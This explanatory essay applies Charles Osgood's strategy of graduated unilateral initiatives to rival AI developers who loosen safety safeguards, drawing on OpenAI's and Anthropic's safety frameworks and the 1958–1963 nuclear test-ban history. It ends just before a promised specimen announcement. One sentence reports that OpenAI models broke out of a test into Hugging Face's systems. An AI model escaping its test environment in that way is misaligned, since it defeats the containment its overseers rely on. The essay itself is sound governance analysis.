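# Restoring AI Safeguards Step by Step: Osgood's Graduated Reciprocation Applied to Rival Developers

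## How rival AI developers loosen safeguards together, and why none tightens them alone

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from these models, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon, protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run), testing before release, or a delay. Safeguards take time and money, so a developer that applies them while its rivals do not may fall behind. If one company loosens its safeguards and others follow, each may later want to restore the old level but see no safe way to do so alone. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out of a similar problem, the nuclear arms race, through small, announced, unilateral steps that grow only as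 the other side reciprocates. Nobody seems to have applied that method by name to AI developers, but the problem it would have to solve is already visible in the companies' own policies.

### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards it will apply at each level of capability. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), a commentary on the website of the research organisation GovAI. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the evaluation organisation METR compared twelve of these policies. They share thresholds at which a capability becomes severely dangerous, security for the model weights, restrictions on the use of a released model, and conditions under which the developer would halt a release or halt development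 altogether.

The frameworks began as voluntary promises. California, New York and the European Union have since started to require frontier developers to publish similar documents. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores twelve developers on 65 criteria, notes that legislation now uses the frameworks as a point of reference. OpenAI has a separate document for these laws, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes protections such as encryption and multi-party approval for access to unreleased weights. The company's older voluntary policy, which includes practices that go beyond the law, also remains in force and contains the competitor clause.

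### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold in each of three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology, for instance, if it gives a person with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises not to release a High model without safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. For Critical models, it also promises to have safeguards during development, and to halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards must be.

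Section 4.3 of the framework makes these promises conditional on rivals. If another developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the level of safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It set itself four conditions:

1. It must rigorously confirm that the rival has in fact done this.
2. It must judge that its own adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
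3. It must acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
4. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information that backs this up.

The shorter announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a rival that "releases" a high-risk system. The full text would also cover a model that a rival has built but not released, though it is hard to see how OpenAI could rigorously confirm much about such a model.

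These are real constraints, and OpenAI says the fourth is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety." But the fourth condition ties OpenAI's minimum only to the rival's level, so the minimum falls whenever the rival's level falls. The second condition also gets easier to meet as things get worse. Once a dangerous and poorly guarded model is on the market, another model with somewhat better safeguards adds less to the total risk than it would have in a safe world. A developer could pass that test several times in a row and end up with much weaker safeguards than it started with.

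Safeguards can also loosen without public acknowledgement. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides in an ordinary review whether safeguards suffice, it considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' deployments.

The framework has no provision for restoring safeguards to their earlier level if the rival improves, and no date on which an adjustment lapses. OpenAI commits only to reviewing the whole document, and potentially updating it, at least once a year. One could generously read its promise to "keep" its safeguards more protective than the rival's as a standing duty, which would require OpenAI to tighten its safeguards if the rival did, but the rival would still have to move first.

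### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used to promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. This implied that it would pause if it could not build those safeguards in time. Anthropic removed the promise on 24 February 2026. It now keeps two lists, one of what it will do regardless of its rivals and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it commits to the second only in part and conditionally. Security good enough to stop states from stealing model weights, for example, has moved to the industry list.

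Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July version, makes a collective-action argument against pausing alone. The risk to society depends on all developers together. If one paused to build protections while others went on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

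The argument is convenient for the company that makes it, and it leans on a premise that is hard to test, namely that the world is safer with Anthropic at the front than with Anthropic paused. Williams and Freund accept that the collective-action problem is real. They also point out what the argument leaves out: an actual pause would have been a credible signal that the risks are serious, and might have pushed others to act. (They had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause, so they count the loss as smaller than many critics do.)

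Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the change besides its rivals. In its announcement, the company said that tests could no longer settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the public case for joint action, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It added that some of the highest safeguards may be impossible for any company alone, and cited a report in which the research organisation RAND calls its top security standard "currently not possible". These reasons would remain even if every competitor tightened its safeguards tomorrow.

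Williams and Freund find that Anthropic lowered none of its existing mitigations. The filters, access controls and security measures that it switched on in May 2025 stayed on, and the new policy commits the company to keep them at least as strong. Anthropic did loosen a commitment about safeguards it had yet to build. That commitment was already conditional, because an older "escape clause" in a footnote would have let Anthropic lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections. On their account, Anthropic used to start from high requirements and would lower them if rivals' stayed low, but it now starts from lower requirements and will raise them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

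A loosened safeguard is harder to restore than a loosened commitment. A company can restore a commitment by publishing a paragraph, which outsiders can check the same day. Restoring a safeguard takes engineers and computing power and sometimes delays a product, and outsiders may not be able to see whether the safeguard is there. Still, a loosened commitment does harm early, because rivals read it and plan around it. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will treat Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding the public risk reports and safety roadmap that Anthropic offered in exchange.

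### A relaxation cascade, step by step

A relaxation cascade is a sequence in which one developer's loosening leads others to loosen. Suppose developers A and B both have models at a dangerous level, and both apply safeguards of strictness 10 on some common scale. B runs short of money and releases its next model at 6. A confirms this, announces an adjustment under a clause like OpenAI's, and goes down to 7. A's product now refuses less and ships sooner, so B loses most of the advantage it had gained and goes down to 4 with its next release. A follows to 5. A has remained more protective than B at every step, as it promised, but its safeguards are now half as strict as when it started.

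Two developers under OpenAI's fourth condition could not both loosen their safeguards in this way, since each would have to stay stricter than the other. A cascade therefore needs at least one developer that loosens for its own reasons, or one that a rival wrongly believes has loosened. Such a mistake is plausible, since Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will lack the information to tell what its competitors are doing. If developer A assumes that developer B lacks safeguards because B has not published them, A can start the cascade by loosening its own.

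Suppose A now wants to return from 5 to 10. This would cost about as much as it did the first time. For example, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of one safeguard, a new monitoring system, at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. A would also get less for the money than before, because B's model is still on the market at 4 and a person looking for dangerous help can use it instead. B has no obligation to follow A up. A clause like OpenAI's permits a developer to loosen its safeguards when a rival does, but doesn't explicitly require it to tighten them when a rival does. B is in the same position as A, so both stay where they are.

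All of this is so far a scenario. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it fears, in which careful developers hold back while others race ahead without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". OpenAI does not appear to have invoked its clause. The clause requires a public acknowledgement, so the lack of one is decent evidence that OpenAI has not used it. The framework itself was still in use in 2026. OpenAI (2026) called it "the foundation" of its approach in May, and in September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied it to the first model that the company placed at the Critical level. However, rivals' conduct can still count in ordinary reviews without any announcement. Anthropic rewrote its policy instead of using the old escape clause. It is harder to tell from outside whether any of the other ten companies with frameworks has quietly adjusted to a rival.

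OpenAI's most visible recent step was to tighten its safeguards. In August 2026, after its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold and tightened security at what it called "great cost" to its research. It didn't wait for anyone else to act first, so developers do sometimes tighten alone, at least when the danger has appeared at their own company. After a cascade of loosening, the safeguards most likely to stay loosened are those that protect everybody else, where the developer bears the burden and gets only a small share of the benefit.

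### Two games that look alike

Whether the developers can restore their safeguards depends on which outcome each most prefers. Game theorists show these preferences in two small tables. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the best outcome for each developer is to be loose while the other is strict:

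| | B strict | B loose |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A loose** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If developer B keeps its safeguards strict, developer A gets a payoff of 4 by loosening its own and 3 by staying strict. If B loosens, A gets 2 by loosening and 1 by staying strict. A does better by loosening in both cases, and B reasons the same way, so they end up with 2 each although both would prefer 3 each. Trust does not help here, because A would loosen even if it were certain that B would stay strict.

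In a stag hunt, also called an assurance game, the best outcome for each is that both are strict. (The name comes from a story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone.)

| | B strict | B loose |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A loose** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Only the 3 and the 4 have changed places. Now A wants to be strict if B is, and the obstacle is doubt about whether B will be. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will be strict. A's expected payoff is 4*p* + (1 − *p*) from being strict and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from loosening, so being strict is better when *p* exceeds one half. If each developer's confidence in the other rises above one half, both can return to the top left cell, where neither has a reason to leave.

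In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint needs further support, which could come from enforcement or repetition. A penalty of more than one point for loosening, imposed by a regulator for example, makes strictness the better choice whatever the rival does. To see how repetition can help, suppose that each developer will be strict as long as the other is, and will loosen for good after the first breach. A breach then gains one point today (4 instead of 3) and loses one point in every later round (2 instead of 3). If *δ* is the weight that a developer gives to the next round relative to the present one, the later losses add up to *δ*/(1 − *δ*), and restraint holds when *δ* is at least one half. A company that expects the next model or two to settle the race will have a much lower *δ*, so repetition will do little to restrain it.

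In both tables the bottom right cell is stable, because a developer that tightens alone falls from 2 to 1. The behaviour of two developers in that cell therefore doesn't show which game they are playing. They could be conditional cooperators, who prefer mutual restraint and will hold back if they expect others to, as in the stag hunt, or racers, who would rather advance while others hold back, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A real pair may well contain one of each.

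The companies' published statements suggest a stag hunt. Anthropic promises in certain cases to match rivals that are safer than itself, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes pacing as a task for collective action among developers, together with government measures that change their incentives. But a developer that prefers to race would also have good reason to publish such statements. A developer considering tightening first therefore does not know which kind of rival it has, and it would risk heavy losses by going straight back to 10 to find out.

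## Osgood's proposal and its rules

Osgood wrote for two governments in much the same position. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could tell whether the other was arming from fear or from ambition, and a large-scale mistake would have been dangerous for either. He named his method in the title of a 1960 paper, *Graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction*. A year later, he told a campus disarmament group that the psychology of the arms race could help halt it, as the Harvard student newspaper reported in *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). His book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* followed in 1962. The method's full name became Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension Reduction. In *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, Osgood (1983) recalled noticing that the initials spelled GRIT while he was doodling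 at a conference. He generally disliked acronyms but kept this one because it suggested the patience the method requires.

### An arms race in reverse

Suppose that state A builds missiles because it fears state B, though it plans no attack. B sees only the missiles and builds its own. Because A assumes that B knows it plans no attack, it takes B's missiles as proof of aggression and builds more. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, gives a real example of A's reasoning. Richard Perle, a former American assistant secretary of defense, once said that when in doubt about Soviet intentions, the United States should build up its arms. If the Soviets were aggressive, it would need the weapons, and if they were not, it would only have wasted money. Perle left out the possibility that a frightened Soviet Union would arm in reply.

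Osgood traced such errors to ordinary habits of mind. People find a consistent picture easier to process than a mixed one, so they assume that if "we" are good, "they" must be bad. Sending troops to a border then looks prudent when we do it and outrageous when they do. Anxiety makes people fall back on their most practised responses just when they need new ones. The rewards of arming, such as a profitable contract, are immediate and concrete, while nuclear war is remote and hard to picture.

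He then looked at how deliberate escalation works. One side takes a step without the other's permission, which pushes the opponent to answer, if it can, with a more aggressive one. The steps are gradual because technology and logistics limit how fast either side can move. The process requires neither a treaty nor trust. Osgood kept this mechanism and changed only its direction, so that each step lowers tension. He called this "an arms race in reverse," as quoted in the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a magazine that reprinted parts of his 1962 book.

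In Osgood's scheme, an initiative is a single unilateral step of restraint taken before any agreement, and the initiator is the state that takes the first one. Reciprocation is a step of restraint that the rival takes in response, which need not be identical to the initiator's. If the rival reciprocates, the initiator can accept somewhat more risk than before and takes a larger step.

The mechanism works less well for reducing tension than for raising it, though. Fear compels a state to answer a threat, because ignoring it could be fatal, but a state that ignores a conciliatory step loses nothing immediately and may even gain. Much of the content of Osgood's rules is meant to put pressure on the other state to reciprocate.

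### The ten rules

The nonproliferation researcher Sarah Bidgood notes that Osgood had expanded his 1962 criteria to ten by 1980, with much more emphasis on protecting the initiator if the other side defects. Osgood's 1983 article sorts the ten into rules for maintaining security, inducing reciprocation, and showing that the steps are genuine.

**Security.** Under Rule 1, no initiative may reduce the initiator's capacity to inflict unacceptable nuclear retaliation. This stops a rival from exploiting a conciliatory step to attack. Osgood also thought the deterrent gave a state enough security to take limited risks, provided that it kept only the minimum it needed and made clear that the weapons were for a second strike. Rule 2 applies the same idea to conventional forces, so that the rival cannot make gains by smaller attacks either. The two sides should keep roughly equal forces wherever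 they confront each other, but both can reduce those forces, beginning in the regions of least tension.

Nobody seems to have adapted these two rules for AI developers. A company has no second strike, and the nearest equivalent is probably the ability to return to full speed while still close enough to the frontier that a rival's brief advantage doesn't decide the race.

Under Rule 3, the size of each step depends on how the rival has responded so far. If the rival reciprocates genuinely and on a suitable scale, the next step can be larger. If it does not, the initiator continues with steps of about the same risk. This keeps the initiator from taking larger steps on the strength of its good intentions alone. Osgood expected the relative risk to stay roughly constant, because each reciprocation makes a larger step about as safe as the smaller one before it.

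Rule 4 requires the initiator to vary its steps by place and kind. The 1962 book, as quoted in the Clinton St. Quarterly, lists cultural, scientific, economic, political and legal steps alongside disarmament. A state that made all its concessions in nuclear submarines, for example, would soon be weak there. It would also keep pressing its rival on a single point, leaving the rival few ways to respond.

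**Inducing reciprocation.** Rule 5 requires initiatives to convey a sincere intent to reduce tension, and forbids mixing them with threats. Osgood reasoned that people react to threats with aggression and to promises with conciliation, and that a government that sends both at once makes neither believable. He therefore wanted the government to signal clearly at the start that its whole policy had changed, and to keep control as tight as in wartime so that no general or ministry could contradict the policy by accident. Rule 5 is hard to reconcile with Rules 1 and 2, which keep a very large threat in place. Osgood's solution was to keep the deterrent explicitly defensive, but a rival still has to believe that description.

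Rule 6 requires the initiator to announce each step publicly, at a reasonable interval before carrying it out, and to identify it as part of a deliberate policy. A sudden unexplained move could alarm a rival, be mistaken for something else, or go unnoticed. Jervis observes that cooperative acts attract less attention than threatening ones, and that American statesmen drew few conclusions from the Soviet Union's willingness to sign the Austrian State Treaty in 1955. By announcing a step, the initiator at least lets the rival know about it and what it is meant to convey. In 1962 Osgood also said that nobody should be able to predict a step before its announcement, presumably so that the rival could not prepare to exploit it, but this condition is missing from the 1983 list.

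Under Rule 7, the announcement should also invite the rival to reciprocate in some form. Osgood thought world opinion would put pressure on a rival that ignored an open invitation. But the initiator should not specify what it wants in return, because a precise request sounds like a demand, and a demand implies punishment for refusal. Osgood also wanted the rival to choose its own response because he thought nothing conciliates an opponent as much as reciprocating voluntarily.

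**Genuineness.** Rule 8 requires the initiator to carry out what it has announced, on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything. Otherwise the announcement would be a bargaining offer, and the rival could wait for a better one. The initiator therefore has to decide whether it can accept the step's risks before announcing it.

Rule 9 is to keep taking steps for a considerable period even if the rival does not respond. Osgood compared this to the steady pounding on a nail, and admitted that it "raises the hackles of most military men". Without this rule, a rival could end the process by failing to respond once. A long series of steps is also harder to dismiss as a publicity exercise than a single step.

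Finally, Rule 10 requires steps to be as unambiguous and as open to verification as possible, because rivals keep secrets from one another and suspect the worst about what they cannot see. Osgood wanted the early steps, where little is at stake, to have an obvious meaning. He hoped they would gradually reduce resistance to inspection, so that later, riskier steps could rely on closer checking.

### Disarmament, treaties and tit-for-tat

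Critics often confused the method with unilateral disarmament. In *Unilateral Initiatives*, written in the mid-1960s, the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz defines unilateral disarmament as the total and rapid dismantling of a military establishment, or at least of its nuclear weapons, whatever the opponent does. Its advocates expect the opponent to follow because doing so is reasonable. Under GRIT, the initiator keeps its deterrent, gives up something smaller, and looks for a response before going further.

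Horowitz also describes unilateral arms limitation, in which a state publishes limits on its own forces and often says what it will do if another state takes advantage of them. A safety framework with a competitor clause, like OpenAI's, is close to this. Such a policy can keep a developer's safeguards at their current level, but it isn't designed to get a rival to strengthen its own.

Before they can agree on a treaty, negotiators must settle what counts as a fair exchange, and each has a reason to wait for the other to concede. GRIT avoids the waiting because either side can take a step without the other's agreement, and the other can respond with a different kind of step. But neither side is obliged to continue. Osgood wrote in 1962, in a passage the Clinton St. Quarterly quotes, that GRIT is "more like courtship than marriage", and he hoped that it would give negotiations the momentum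 they lacked. Horowitz suspected instead that unilateral steps would become feasible only once the two governments were already negotiating and had calmed disputes such as those over Berlin and Cuba.

Tit-for-tat is a strategy for repeated games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player cooperates in the first round, then copies the other player's previous move. Two such players who start by cooperating will continue indefinitely. But if both have just loosened their safeguards, each copies the other and both stay loose indefinitely. A single misreading also does lasting damage. If developer A wrongly believes that developer B loosened in round 3, A loosens in round 4. B copies that in round 5, while A copies B's restraint from round 4, and they keep alternating.

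GRIT is for rivals who have already abandoned restraint. The initiator restrains itself even though the rival's last move was unrestrained, and it continues if the rival doesn't respond at first. It adjusts to the rival's behavior mainly by changing the size of its next step. OpenAI's competitor clause, by comparison, contains only part of tit-for-tat's rule for punishing a rival's defection.

### Etzioni's gradualism

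The sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed a strategy much like GRIT at the same time. His "gradualism" begins with limited gestures that ask for nothing in return and serve only to open communication and build some trust. Arms reductions come later. In a February 1962 talk at Harvard, covered by the student newspaper in *'Gradualist' Stresses Synchronized Peace*, Etzioni proposed reducing conventional weapons first and nuclear weapons second. He reasoned that conventional weapons were the ones used in armed subversion, so giving them up would remove a likely route to war. He saw arms control as a stage on the way to abolishing the weapons.

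Osgood also allowed cultural and scientific steps, so his programme and Etzioni's could look alike in their first months. Unlike Etzioni, Osgood wanted every announcement to invite reciprocation, and he made later steps depend on the response from the beginning. Etzioni's opening gestures carry less risk, and a suspicious rival can accept them without seeming to give in, but they reveal less about the side that makes them. An AI developer could praise its rivals' safety research, for example, whether or not it intended to restrain itself.

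### Would a hostile rival see weakness?

The main objection to GRIT came from people who had drawn their lessons from the 1930s. Jervis contrasts two models of how wars start. In the spiral model, two states that could have settled their differences exaggerate each other's hostility and make it worse by relying on threats. In the Second World War model, which underlies deterrence theory, an aggressor underestimates how far other states will go to resist it. Those states may encourage the mistake by offering compromises that the aggressor takes for weakness.

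A teaching handout, MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, describes the next steps. The aggressor concludes that its threats produced the concession, so it makes new demands with new threats. When the other side finally stands firm, the aggressor does not believe it and goes too far. A government that mistakes one model for the other will therefore make matters worse, either by making threats in a spiral or by making concessions to an aggressor.

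According to the handout, concessions are most dangerous when the rival is an aggressor and knows it, when its claims are illegitimate, when it is strong, and when its gains help it take more. The last condition should especially worry an AI developer. If a rival uses a few months' lead to build its next model faster, a small concession now could lead to a larger loss later. One advantage of a GRIT initiative over the concessions in the deterrence model is that it doesn't answer a demand. The initiator chooses the step and the moment, so the rival has less reason to think its own pressure produced the concession.

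Osgood accepted part of the objection. He warned that a large, sudden first step could look like a lack of confidence in one's own strength and encourage aggression, which is one reason he insisted on small steps. To the rest, he answered that every policy in the nuclear age carries risk, including doing nothing when tension is high, and that with GRIT "the risk comes in small packages". Apart from laboratory experiments, the only sustained trial Osgood could cite was President Kennedy's series of initiatives in 1963.

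His reply works for single steps. Suppose the initiator starts with a step of size 1 and adds 1 each time the rival answers in full. The rival answers three times, then ignores the fourth step. The initiator has given 10 units of restraint, 4 more than its rival. Under Rules 3 and 9, it should continue for a while with steps of about the same risk. If that means the same size, two more unanswered steps leave it 12 ahead. The risks of small steps add up, and among the ten rules only the minimum forces in Rules 1 and 2 limit the total. Matthew Bunn, in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), describes Osgood's steps as reversible, so that a disappointed initiator could take them back without major loss. Reversibility would help a great deal, but it isn't one of the ten rules.

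A patient racer could also exploit the growth in the steps by answering the small ones and defecting when a large one came along. Bidgood cites the international relations scholar Nicholas Wheeler, who objects that GRIT has no mechanism to ensure that a partner who proved trustworthy over small stakes will remain so when the stakes and the temptation grow. A rival's answers to steps of sizes 1 to 3 are some evidence about how it will behave at size 4, but weaker evidence than a hopeful initiator may think.

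How much these dangers matter depends on the rival. Jervis argues that people who quarrel over the two models mostly disagree about a particular state's intentions. He thinks states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, which favours Osgood. But he warns that rising tension does not prove that misperception is the cause. The United States and Japan escalated through the 1930s because their aims in China were incompatible. Horowitz made a similar complaint about GRIT, that its supporters treated the Cold War as a failure of will when the two powers had conflicting interests. A relaxation cascade among AI developers could likewise come from conflicting interests rather than misperception.

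In a formal analysis of both models, Acemoglu (2023) separates three sources of conflict: mistrust (uncertainty about a rival's preferences or capabilities), misperception of its actions, and misunderstandings about what each side believes the other believes. Osgood's rules on announcement and verification directly address misperception and misunderstanding. They can do less about mistrust, because a developer that intends to keep racing can also announce a small step and let outsiders check it.

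Jervis recommends that a state unable to resolve its uncertainty choose policies that will not fail disastrously if their assumptions are wrong. These policies should combine firmness and a credible willingness to fight with reassurance and attention to the other side's interests. GRIT is a reasonable attempt at such a policy, although Osgood was much more suspicious of mixing threats with promises. In his 1976 book, quoted in Domsalla's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, Jervis also advised people who debate policy to ask what behaviour by the adversary they would count as evidence against their own view. Before its first announcement, an initiator could decide which responses from the rival would justify a larger step and how much silence would change its mind about the rival.

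## Announcing a first step without a bargain

If an AI developer restored a safeguard without saying so, its rivals might mistake the sudden rise in refusals for a technical fault. The advance announcement that Osgood required makes the meaning of the step clear. If the announcement is precise, outsiders with the right access can also check whether the developer followed through. They can find out whether a filter was running on 1 March, but not whether a company broke a promise to "take biosecurity seriously".

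The announcement also puts the initiator's reputation at risk. Let *g* be what a developer would gain by quietly dropping a safeguard it had promised, *r* the damage to its reputation if people found out, and *q* the probability that they would. The developer has reason to keep its word when *qr* is greater than *g*. If *g* is 10 and *r* is 30, it has reason to do so when it thinks the chance of exposure is above one third. A precise announcement raises *q* because outsiders know what to look for and when. It probably raises *r* too, because the developer can't explain the breach away as a misunderstanding. Horowitz described a version for states in which a government publishes a timetable for its reductions and develops as much international inspection as its rival wants.

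For AI developers, part of *r* comes from the law. California's 2025 frontier AI law prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risks.

Reputation may still not be enough to make a rival keep its promise. Between 1958 and 1963, rival nuclear powers restrained their testing on the basis of public statements, abandoned that restraint, and then restored much of it.

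### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. The United States was weeks away from starting a large series in the Pacific, so it would have had to abandon months of preparation to match a step that required little sacrifice from the Soviet Union. The US government dismissed the announcement as propaganda and went ahead with its tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn.

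The next announcement was more successful. On 22 August, a day after an international conference of experts on detecting tests ended, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American testing for a year from the opening of treaty talks on 31 October, unless the Soviet Union tested. Britain made a similar offer. All three powers hurried to finish their tests before the deadline, but the Soviet Union tested twice more, on 1 and 3 November. Eisenhower said that these tests released the United States from its pledge, though it would still refrain from testing for the time being. His restraint succeeded, and none of the three powers tested again for almost three years.

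Nobody had signed anything, though. Each government had made its own statement with its own conditions, and these diverged over time. In August 1959 the Soviet Union promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did. That December Eisenhower let his own pledge lapse, saying that the United States considered itself free to test but would give notice first. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union could argue that France was one of the Western powers and that its own promise therefore no longer held.

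On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, blaming the French tests and Western threats over Berlin, and it did so on 1 September. It carried out more than fifty explosions in about two months, including the largest in history, at roughly 50 megatons, so it must have been preparing for a long time while its public pledge was in force. The United States resumed underground tests on 15 September and atmospheric ones the following April. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year.

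Osgood expected world opinion to restrain governments, but it did little here. Leaders of the non-aligned states opened a conference in Belgrade on the day of the first Soviet test, but their reaction to it was mild. In a broadcast in March 1962, President Kennedy said that the United States had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium."

### Kennedy's speech and the Soviet answers

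In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union. He announced that American, British and Soviet negotiators would soon meet in Moscow to discuss a nuclear test ban. He also declared that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. "We will not be the first to resume," he said, and added that the declaration was no substitute for a treaty.

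Kennedy's pledge didn't need inspectors because an atmospheric explosion is very hard to hide. The United States remained free to test underground, and its laboratories could prepare to resume atmospheric tests if the Soviet Union did. Matthew Bunn writes in a Belfer Center article that Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book. Whether or not Kennedy was applying it, the pledge fits most of Osgood's rule on announcements because it was public, precise, and part of an openly declared change of policy. It was conditional on other states not testing, but Kennedy made it without waiting for a Soviet promise.

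The Soviet answers came quickly, and the two governments were soon acting together:

| Date in 1963 | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 June | The Soviet Union lets the UN Security Council send observers to Yemen |
| Mid-June | Soviet newspapers print Kennedy's speech in full, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, welcomes it |
| 20 June | The two governments sign an agreement to set up a direct "hotline" |
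| 2 July | Khrushchev proposes a ban that leaves out underground tests |
| 15 July | American, British and Soviet negotiators begin work in Moscow |
| 25 July | They initial the text of the treaty |
| 5 August | The three governments sign it |
| 10 October | It enters into force |

The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground tests if the radioactive debris stays within the testing state's borders. A party can withdraw if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests, but it has to give three months' notice, compared with the two days the Soviet Union gave before resuming nuclear tests in 1961.

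### What Etzioni found, and other explanations

The magazine Waging Nonviolence (2013) describes the treaty as a result of the steps Kennedy took. The fullest argument for this view is Etzioni's 1967 article "The Kennedy Experiment", in the *Western Political Quarterly*. He treated the months from June to November 1963 as a rough test of the theory that unilateral gestures lower tension. He found that the Soviet Union answered most American gestures with gestures of its own, and that tension fell as the gestures accumulated and stopped falling when they ceased. Etzioni was hardly a neutral judge, since he had proposed a strategy of this kind himself.

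Etzioni acknowledged that the gestures required little sacrifice. The United States had recently finished a large series of tests, and its scientists needed a year or more to analyze the data. He wrote that Khrushchev responded in part by announcing an end to the production of strategic bombers, which the Soviet Union was already phasing out.

At least three other things were pushing the two governments together, including the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. An essay in The New York Review of Books doubts that public fear of fallout could have produced the treaty alone, and credits the shock of the crisis and Khrushchev's desperate need to escape the cost of the arms race. Both probably mattered a great deal, but if they had been enough, the treaty would probably have come that winter, while the shock was fresh. Instead the negotiators got stuck on how many inspections to allow each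 year, with Moscow offering two or three and Washington wanting at least seven.

The quarrel between the Soviet Union and China fits the dates better. Beijing published a long attack on Soviet policy on 14 June. Chinese and Soviet delegations met in Moscow from 5 July but failed to settle their differences, and the test-ban talks opened in the city before those meetings had ended. Khrushchev had less and less to lose in Beijing by making a deal with Washington. The quarrel may explain his behaviour in July better than Kennedy's speech does. It explains the Yemen vote less convincingly, because that vote took place on 11 June, before Beijing published its attack.

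The governments were also already negotiating. Khrushchev had agreed to the Moscow meeting before Kennedy spoke, and officials had been discussing the hotline since the spring. Even the treaty's central compromise predated the speech. James Goodby writes in his history for the Hoover Institution that Western leaders had sometimes suggested a moratorium on atmospheric tests while negotiators worked out how to verify a ban on underground ones. Moscow had resisted exempting underground tests, partly because it thought the United States and Britain would have a technical advantage in them. So on this point, the speech can at most have made Khrushchev willing to accept an idea he had previously rejected. This case seems to fit fairly well with Horowitz's suspicion that unilateral steps become feasible only once governments are negotiating.

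Kennedy gave up little by pausing tests, so his pledge is weak evidence of his intentions. A president who planned to resume testing in 1965 could have given the same speech. The Soviet Union gave up just as little with its announcement of March 1958, but that announcement failed. The difference was in how much the other side would have had to give up in response. In 1958 the United States was about to start testing. By June 1963 the Soviet Union had already finished its own series, the previous December, so Khrushchev could match the American pause without giving up much. An AI developer might likewise get a better response by announcing a step soon after its rival has released a major model than by announcing it a month before the release.

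These causes all operated at once in a single case, so nobody can measure how much the announcement contributed. The announcement probably helped two governments that already wanted a deal to reach one faster. The case is poor evidence that an announcement would persuade a rival that didn't want a deal.

### Why the gestures stopped

By the autumn of 1963 the exchange was slowing. Etzioni gave three reasons: the administration thought hopes for further agreements were too high, allies (especially West Germany) were objecting more and more bitterly, and an election year was approaching. On his account, the slowdown came largely from the initiator's growing caution, while the rival was still responding. Kennedy, who had started the exchange, was then assassinated on 22 November.

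Bunn, writing for the Belfer Center, thinks Etzioni dated the end of the exchange too early and missed initiatives that continued under President Johnson. Bunn lists reciprocal cuts in the production of material for nuclear weapons, in defence budgets, and in front-line troops in Central Europe. If he is right, the exchange faded over a longer period, during which Khrushchev fell from power and the Vietnam War escalated.

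The treaty survived, but it moved testing underground more than it reduced it. Both superpowers carried out more underground tests after 1963 than they had carried out tests of any kind before. People breathed in less fallout, but the weapons kept improving. A developer could do something similar by restoring a filter on its public product while its own staff and agents kept using the same model without one. The announcement should make clear which uses it covers.

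### A specimen announcement

Nobody seems to have drafted a statement of this kind for an AI developer. The statement below, its company and its dates are fictional. It applies Osgood's rules and the lessons of 1958 to 1963 to a single safeguard, a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons.

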